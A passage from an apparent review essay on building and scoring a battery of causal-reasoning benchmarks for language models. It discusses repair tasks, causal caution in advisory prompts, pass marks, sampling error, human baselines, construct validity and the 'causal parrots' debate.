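with negative values counted as 0. A fix passes if B is at least 0.9. In the greenhouse, if 1,040 is the best possible yield, the fix has to reach about 1,005. The explanation needs a score of at least 0.8 for naming a signal of the hidden cause, the misleading signals and the direction of each effect. Chen and colleagues accept an answer only if both parts pass.

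In the other part, QUERY, the model has a specific question to answer, such as listing every cause of a variable or choosing a treatment that helps without harming a protected group. It can request data and run experiments, but it has only four turns. The table compares the two parts for four models. It shows two versions of QUERY, one in which the model works from a single prompt with code and one that divides the work into planning, analysis and other stages.

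| Model | QUERY, single prompt | QUERY, in stages | REPAIR, accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 86% | 94% | 17% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 79% | 90% | 2% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 77% | 47% | 32% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 77% | 41% | 43% |

Gemini was among the best at answering a question that someone else had formulated, but it almost never repaired a system. Astra was the best at repairs but did badly on QUERY when the work was split into stages. This is the clearest evidence among these benchmarks that deciding what to investigate is a separate ability from answering causal questions, although different turn limits may explain some of the contrast.

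The simulator can score every experiment as if it were the final answer, which let Chen and colleagues see where the models went wrong. In its first run, Astra individually tested a control that affects the hidden cause in 94% of the systems, but it tried a working fix in only 50%. When it didn't, it had usually missed a second control or the right dose. Across the 12 models, agents that had tried a working fix recommended it 95% of the time. No model fixed more than 6% of the systems with two independent causes, or more than 6% of those in which a treatment helps one group and harms another.

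A simple program ranks the controls by how closely they vary with the output, tests the top three in both directions and then adjusts the dose. It fixed 53% of the 540 systems in the full test set, while Claude Opus 5.5 fixed 36.5%. The program had some advantages, because it kept all the data in memory and didn't need to describe its experiments in words. But its success shows that a model can fix many of the systems by careful trial and error, with little causal understanding. The program explained the causes badly and fixed none of the systems with two independent causes or opposite effects in two groups, so those systems and the explanations are better tests of causal reasoning.

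REPAIR would fit into a GLUE-style score more easily than one might expect given its complexity, because the simulator does most of the marking and the result is a single percentage. A language model only translates the agents' requests and answers into simulator settings, and using a second translator changed none of the verdicts on the fixes.

### Holding back a claim

Sometimes the right answer to a causal question is that the evidence can't settle it. *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (Okumura, 2026) tested whether models still give this answer when a user wants practical advice. Its six scenarios, written in Japanese, describe companies that adopted AI tools and then saw an improvement that could have another explanation. An academic prompt asks whether the data show that the tools caused the improvement, while an advisory prompt asks for help with a business decision.

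Okumura collected 60 answers from each of four models for each kind of prompt, 480 in all. Claude Opus 4.7 scored each answer from 0 to 3. An answer counted as cautious if it scored at least 2, which required a specific alternative explanation, such as another change in the company at the same time. The last column comes from a second round, in which Okumura asked the models to reconsider each advisory answer "from the perspective of causal relationships".

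| Model | Academic prompt | Advisory prompt | After a request to reconsider |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 100% | 16.7% | 93.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 100% | 18.3% | 98.3% |
| GPT-5.5 | 100% | 16.7% | 100% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 91.7% | 6.7% | 73.3% |

Okumura suggests that the models can be cautious but that their training to be helpful suppresses this when a user wants advice. Their recovery after one short request does show that they had the ability. The drop is much harder to interpret, because the academic and advisory prompts differ in more than tone. Five of the six advisory prompts contain no statistics, although Okumura writes that both kinds gave the same ones. In one academic prompt, a research institute produced 30% more reports after it adopted AI. The matching advisory prompt only says that a manager has ordered a department to adopt AI fully, and asks for a plan. Each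 conversation started afresh, so the model answering the advisory prompt had never seen the 30% figure and had no causal claim to question.

In the only advisory prompt with a statistic, the user reports that report-writing time fell by 40% at a consulting firm and asks how their own company should judge whether to adopt AI. Three of the models gave cautious answers all ten times, and Gemini did so four times. The models were therefore cautious in 34 of 40 answers when they had evidence to be cautious about, although the user also asked more openly for a judgment in this prompt than in the others.

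The ability still matters, because an adviser should mention that a plan rests on an untested assumption, even if nobody asks. Tests whose questions always have an answer can't detect a failure to do this. A better version of Okumura's experiment would put the same data in both prompts. It would also include cases where a good trial does support the causal claim, because a model that always hedges would get a perfect score on the six scenarios. With both changes, the share of right judgments could become a task score in a battery of tests.

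### What these tests would cost a battery

Causal tests have far fewer questions than GLUE, which had about 425,000 test questions. CausalPitfalls has 75, CausalReasoningBenchmark has 174 and InterveneBench's test set has 74. Chen and colleagues compared models on 54 of their 540 repair problems. In three runs on those 54, the share of GPT-6.1 Sol's repairs that were accepted was 43%, 22% and 31%. If REPAIR were one of nine equally weighted tasks, as in GLUE, that 21-point range would change the overall score by 2.3 points, more than XLNet's lead over people in July 2019. A causal battery would need many more problems or repeated runs, and each run requires a long investigation rather than a single label.

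Each mistake in a test also matters more when the set is small. Chen and colleagues report that one of the 70 main QUERY tasks has no answer the marking would accept. In 66 of the 70, a common piece of software treated the value "None" as missing data, so the summaries given to the agents left it out.

Results also depend on the setup in which a model works. Shi and colleagues built a system of seven specialised agents that draft a study design, test it on made-up data and criticise the result. The system raised GPT-5.1's score from 0.578 to 0.665. In REPAIR, the model normally sees only its last result and its own notes. When Chen and colleagues let GPT-6 Astra see the whole conversation, its acceptance rate rose from 41% to 56%. Doubling the number of experiments raised Claude Opus 5.5's acceptance rate from 17% to 30%.

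GLUE's organisers could rank systems by their answers alone, without controlling how they produced them. A causal battery that allows tools would have to give every model the same tools, memory and number of experiments, or rank each combination of model and tools as a separate entry. Chen and colleagues chose the first option, and kept the limited memory so that every model has the same information. A hospital or factory would have no reason to limit memory this way, so the score that compares models most fairly may underestimate what they can do in practice.

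## Deciding when a model has passed

GLUE's organisers ranked models by average score, so they never had to decide whether any model was good enough. CLUE would need such a decision, because Yang and colleagues describe its tasks as ones that a model "should be able to complete in order to be considered successful" at causal reasoning. Each task therefore needs a pass mark, but the paper doesn't suggest any.

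A model can have a high average and still fail a rule that sets a minimum score for every task. A model that scores 95 on eight tasks and 20 on the ninth averages 86.7, just below GLUE's human baseline of 87.1. If every task had a pass mark of 80, that model would fail, while a model that scored 82 on all nine would pass. DeBERTa's average on SuperGLUE was higher than the human average in January 2021, but people still scored higher on five of the eight tasks, so it would have failed a rule that a model must match people on every task.

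Current models show the same split on *CausalDS*, the test in which Leban generates data and a story from the same causal model. On the harder of its two exams, GLM 5.3 had the best overall score of 12 models but answered only 73% of the right-or-wrong questions correctly. GPT-6 Astra answered 90% correctly and came fourth. The overall score also depends on numerical answers, and Astra's uncertainty ranges for its estimates were weak.

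### Sampling error and repeated tests

A model's score on a task depends partly on which questions happen to be in the test. Suppose a model would get 90% of all possible questions of some kind right, and the test has 146 of them, as GLUE's pronoun task does. The 95% interval for its score is

90% ± 1.96 × √(0.9 × 0.1 / 146), or about 90% ± 5 points.

If the pass mark is 90%, this model will pass only about half the time. To have a 95% chance of passing, it would need to get nearly 94% of all such questions right. A model that would get 85% right still has about a 4% chance of passing. With 1,500 questions, the interval shrinks to about 1.5 points either way.

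The more tasks a battery has, the more likely it is to fail a competent model. Suppose such a model has a 95% chance of passing each task, and the results are independent. It would pass all of eight tasks 66% of the time (0.95⁸). CaLM, the 2024 evaluation with 46 causal tasks in two languages, has 92 targets, and the model would pass all of them less than 1% of the time (0.95⁹²). In practice some failures would have a common cause, such as a confusing format that several tasks share, so the true chance would be higher, but still low.

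The table compares two ways to soften the rule, for the competent model and for a model with the same skills except that it always fails one of the eight tasks.

| Rule | Competent model, 8 tasks | Competent model, 92 tasks | Model that lacks one skill, 8 tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pass every task at the first attempt | 66% | 1% | 0% |
| Fail at most one task | 94% | 5% | 70% |
| Pass every task, with one retake of each failed task | 98% | 79% | 0% |

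Allowing one failure defeats the purpose of the rule, because the model that lacks a skill would then usually pass. Retakes with new questions work much better, and a program that generates questions makes them easy to offer. Retakes also help weak models a little, since the model with a 4% chance of passing by luck would have about an 8% chance with one retake.

A model can also answer the same question differently on different attempts. Leban ran every model three times and counted the questions it got right at least once and those it got right every time. On the harder exam, GPT-5.5 and Claude Fable 5.1 both got 90.7% of the right-or-wrong questions correct at least once, but Fable got 81.4% right all three times and GPT-5.5 only 63.9%. With a pass mark of 90%, four of the 12 models would pass if a question counted as correct after one right answer in three attempts, and none would pass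 if all three answers had to be right. Someone who can check each answer might accept the looser rule, but a hospital that asks once and acts on the answer needs the stricter one.

### People as the standard

Nangia and Bowman used paid non-experts to set GLUE's human baseline. The same approach could also work for causal questions about everyday texts, since people scored above 90% at all three levels of *METER*, which asks three questions about each short text.

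A pass mark based on untrained people's scores works badly for formal questions. Dettki, Lake and colleagues (2025) note in *Do Large Language Models Reason Causally Like Us?* that solving CLadder's problems takes a college-level statistics class and pen and paper, so the pass mark would be very low.

Psychologists have measured people on simpler formal questions. Kolvoort, Davis and colleagues (2024), in *Models of Variability in Probabilistic Causal Judgments*, described one cause with two possible effects, such as low interest rates that lead to small trade deficits and to high retirement savings. They told participants that each of the three was present half the time, and that the cause produced each effect 75% of the time. For an effect to occur in half of all cases, other factors must produce it 20% of the time. With the cause present, its probability is then 20% + 75% × 80% = 80%.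 The correct answers follow from these numbers:

- If the cause is present, each effect has an 80% probability, whether or not the other effect occurred.
- If both effects are present, the probability of the cause is 0.8² / (0.8² + 0.2²) = 94%.
- If one effect is present and the other is absent, the probability of the cause is 50%.

Many people answered 50% even when the correct answer was 80% or 94%. Each of the 29 participants answered every kind of question 20 times, with different stories and variables. On average, two of a person's answers to the same kind of question differed by 11 to 14 percentage points. If a pass required an answer within 5 points of the correct one, the same person could easily pass one version of a question and fail the next.

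People also make systematic mistakes. If we already know that interest rates are low, learning that the trade deficit is small should not change our estimate of retirement savings, but people tend to think it makes high savings more likely. *A Magic Act in Causal Reasoning* (Rehder, 2025) reports that more than a dozen studies have found this error. Rehder's explanation is that people imagine only a few possible situations, starting with those where everything is present or everything is absent, so things seem to go together more than they should. In a new experiment with four causal links, the error disappeared when the cause in one link prevented its effect, because no situation then fitted all four links. A human baseline would therefore depend on how many questions of each kind the designer included.

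People also often make mistakes when reasoning about two causes of the same effect. Suppose a pump stops if it has fault A or fault B, and for no other reason. The faults are independent, and each is present in half of all pumps. If a pump has stopped, the chance that it has fault A is two thirds. If we then find fault B, the chance of A falls to one half, and if we rule out B, it rises to one. Psychologists call this explaining away. People adjust in the right direction, but Rehder reports that they adjust much less than they should.

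Getting the direction of a causal chain right doesn't guarantee the right graph. *Causal Structure Learning in Continuous Systems* found that people classified 82% of causal links correctly. But when one variable affected another only through a third, they correctly left out the direct arrow just 16% of the time, compared with 33% expected from guessing.

In *Do LLMs Share Human-Like Biases?*, Dettki, Wu and Rehder (2026) gave more than 20 models the same 11 questions that 48 undergraduates had answered in an earlier experiment. The questions described two independent causes of one effect. Most models treated the causes as independent and explained away more strongly than the students did. A pass mark that required human-like answers would have failed models for reasoning more correctly than the students.

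The questions didn't include the probabilities, so no single number was correct. The students seemed to allow for causes that the story didn't mention, while most models relied almost entirely on the stated ones. Relying only on the stated causes is better in a logic exercise, but a doctor who forgot that a symptom could have another cause would make a bad diagnosis. For such questions, a test can fairly check the pattern of the answers, such as whether the probability given for one cause falls once the other is found, but not whether each answer matches a particular number.

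Trained analysts would be a better standard for formal questions and for tests that involve data, but they would have to answer the same questions as the models, with the same tools and time limits, which is expensive. Only 32.4% of the articles reviewed in *Measuring what Matters* compared models with any human baseline, expert or not.

People's judgments may be the only standard for questions about blame and single events. *Causality for Large Language Models* describes the MoCa dataset, which has 144 causal stories and 62 moral ones, with yes-or-no answers from 25 people for each. But 25 people are too few to settle a close question. If 60% of the population would answer yes, most of a group of 25 will answer no about 15% of the time. It would be fairer to ask the model what share of people would answer yes.

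### Correct answers and practical needs

Even when a formula gives the correct answer, a pass mark of 100% would be too strict, because careful analysts make slips and some official answers are wrong. If 3% of the official answers were wrong, a perfect reasoner would score about 97%.

A model can also meet a high pass mark despite a serious weakness if the mark covers several kinds of question. On *CausalDS* the correct response is sometimes that the data can't answer the question. Leban found that models which got nearly all the answerable questions right recognised only about half of the unanswerable ones. In a test with 80 answerable and 20 unanswerable questions, such a model would score about 90%. The designer would need a separate pass mark for the unanswerable questions to catch this weakness.

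A pass mark based on the needs of a particular use is more natural, but it varies widely from one use to another. If a correct answer saves an analyst one hour and an undetected wrong answer wastes 50, the model must be right more than 50 times out of 51, or about 98% of the time, to be worth using. If the model only suggests possible causes, the analyst spends five minutes checking each one, and a good suggestion saves an hour, then only more than one suggestion in 12 needs to be good. The same model could easily fail for the first use and pass for the second. A general battery can't have a single pass mark of this kind, but its designers could publish the scores and let each user set their own pass mark.

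### What a pass would establish

Freiesleben and Zezulka (2025) argue in *The Benchmarking Epistemology* that a score supports a conclusion only together with further assumptions, so even a fair pass mark isn't enough to show what a pass means. They borrow a procedure from educational testing, which is to state the conclusion, list the conditions that would make it valid, gather evidence for and against those conditions, and narrow the conclusion to what the evidence supports. The table applies this procedure to a model that has passed a set of causal questions. The first three conclusions correspond to kinds of inference that they distinguish.

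| Conclusion | What else must be true |
|---|---|
| The model would do about as well on more questions from the same source. | The test questions are a large enough random sample, and the model has not trained on them. |
| It would do about as well on other tests of the same skill. | The result doesn't depend on the format, the subject or the wording. |
| It can reason causally. | The tasks cover what we mean by causal reasoning, and nothing else gives the answers away. |
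| A hospital can rely on it. | The hospital's questions resemble the test's, and the model notices when it lacks information. |

A generator of new questions makes the first conclusion fairly easy to support, but the others need evidence from outside the test. Okumura makes this point about CLadder, whose prompts are always complete, so a pass doesn't show that a model would decline to answer when information is missing.

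The third conclusion also depends on what "causal reasoning" means. *The Benchmark Trap* (2026) adopts a distinction between a background concept, which different people understand differently, and a systematised concept, the definition that a test's designers choose. A lawyer, an epidemiologist and a philosopher all use the background concept of causal reasoning, and Pearl's ladder is one way to systematise it. A battery might measure causal reasoning as Pearl defines it perfectly and still miss what the lawyer cares about, such as who had a duty to act.

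*The Benchmark Trap* concludes that many benchmarks are largely useless because they lack evidence of construct validity. That conclusion is too strong for benchmarks that researchers use only to compare models. GLUE, for example, showed the value of pretraining. The objection applies much more strongly to a pass rule, because passing a model implies that it has the ability being tested.

Such claims can easily be wrong under current practice. *Measuring what Matters* reviewed 445 articles and found that 53.4% gave evidence that their benchmark measured what its name suggested, and only 16% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. These figures are approximate because two reviewers coding the same article agreed only moderately.

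*Measurement Without Validity* (2026) points out that even when a fixed rule marks every answer, someone still has to show that the rule measures the intended ability. For example, Xu and Fu's fixed rule marked correct calculations as wrong on questions with changed numbers.

*Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* argues that many imperfect tests of an ability can together give a better estimate than any one of them, because their errors average out. This works only for errors that differ from test to test. If all the causal tests include the graph in the prompt, averaging their scores will not show whether a model can answer correctly without it.

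A claim that fits the evidence would state the test conditions. For example, one could write, "Without tools, the model answered at least 90% of new questions correctly on each of three attempts when the prompt gave the causal graph and all the numbers for up to five yes-or-no variables." Readers could then judge how far this is from the causal reasoning they need.

### The causal parrots argument

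Some researchers doubt that any set of right answers would show causal reasoning in a language model. In *Causal Parrots*, Zečević, Willig and colleagues (2023) ask how language models can correctly answer any questions about interventions, given the causal hierarchy theorem. They attribute the correct answers to training text that already states causal facts, such as altitude's effect on temperature.

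They illustrate this with the correlation between a country's chocolate consumption and its number of Nobel laureates. Suppose that wealth contributes to both, and toss a fair coin for each of three variables: Z for whether a country is wealthy, and E₁ and E₂ for other influences. Then

X ← Z and E₁ (high chocolate consumption)
Y ← Z and E₂ (many laureates)

A quarter of all countries have many Nobel laureates, but half of the countries that eat a lot of chocolate do, because they are all wealthy. If every country ate a lot of chocolate, the share with many laureates would still be a quarter, though someone with only the records might wrongly predict a half. A model trained on text saying that chocolate doesn't affect Nobel prizes can give the right answer without being able to work out the effect of an intervention.

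Zečević and colleagues conjecture that a language model gives the right causal answer only when the fact was in its training data and giving that answer minimised its training error. They say that a proof would have to identify where the causal facts in the training data came from, show that answering with those facts minimised training error, and show that models do answer with them. They consider the first two steps infeasible or at least extremely difficult, so they tested only the last.

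Zečević and colleagues' experiments included 20 questions about causal chains, such as whether A causes C if A causes B and B causes C. GPT-3 got 45% right and GPT-4 got all of them. They warn that an earlier version of their paper was online before GPT-4's training, so the model may have seen the questions. Answering "yes" every time would have scored 75%. But GPT-4 also correctly answered all six questions about chains of made-up things called Quab, Blaong and Wahrg.

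On a narrow reading of the conjecture, a model can only repeat particular facts it has seen. Correct answers to new questions about invented systems count strongly against this, and the evidence has grown since 2023. GPT-6 Astra got 96% of the right-or-wrong questions correct on the more realistic *CausalDS* exam, although a program had generated all of the exam's causal models and data. On a broad reading, a model may also learn general rules from text, such as how to adjust for a common cause, and apply them to new cases. The conjecture then fits the results, but the model is doing much the same thing as a student who learned the rules from a textbook.

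The opposite view is that causal reasoning is nothing more than answering causal questions correctly. Pearl proposed a "mini-Turing test", in which a machine receives a story and answers causal questions about it. *Artificial Intelligence is stupid and causal reasoning won't fix it* (2020) describes the obvious objection that a machine could pass by looking up answers in a huge table. Such a table would be impractical, given Pearl and Mackenzie's estimate of 30 million queries for only ten variables. *A Quantitative Definition of Intelligence* (2026) makes a stronger argument about arithmetic. A finite rulebook that can multiply any two numbers must contain a method, because no finite table could hold every answer. The same is true of a system that can answer causal questions whatever numbers they contain. But the method might still be wrong, such as subtracting one survival rate from the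 other even when a drug harms some patients.

*Causes in neuron diagrams, and testing causal reasoning in Large Language Models* (2025) shows how tempting it is to infer understanding from right answers. Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash correctly answered 20 of 25 questions about diagrams in which some events trigger or block others. In its correct answers, it changed one event and kept everything before it fixed, as a person normally would. The paper tentatively concludes that some models imagine causal scenarios as people do. Twenty-five questions are weak evidence for this, although we also judge people's causal reasoning mainly by what they say and do.

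The two views disagree about whether a machine that could answer every possible causal question would be reasoning causally. No battery can ask every question, so for any real model the dispute is mostly about how it would do on the questions left out. Someone who equates causal reasoning with right answers still has to show that the model would get those right, and someone who suspects parroting should expect it to fail on them. Designers can test this by asking about kinds of causal structure and subject matter that they have kept private.
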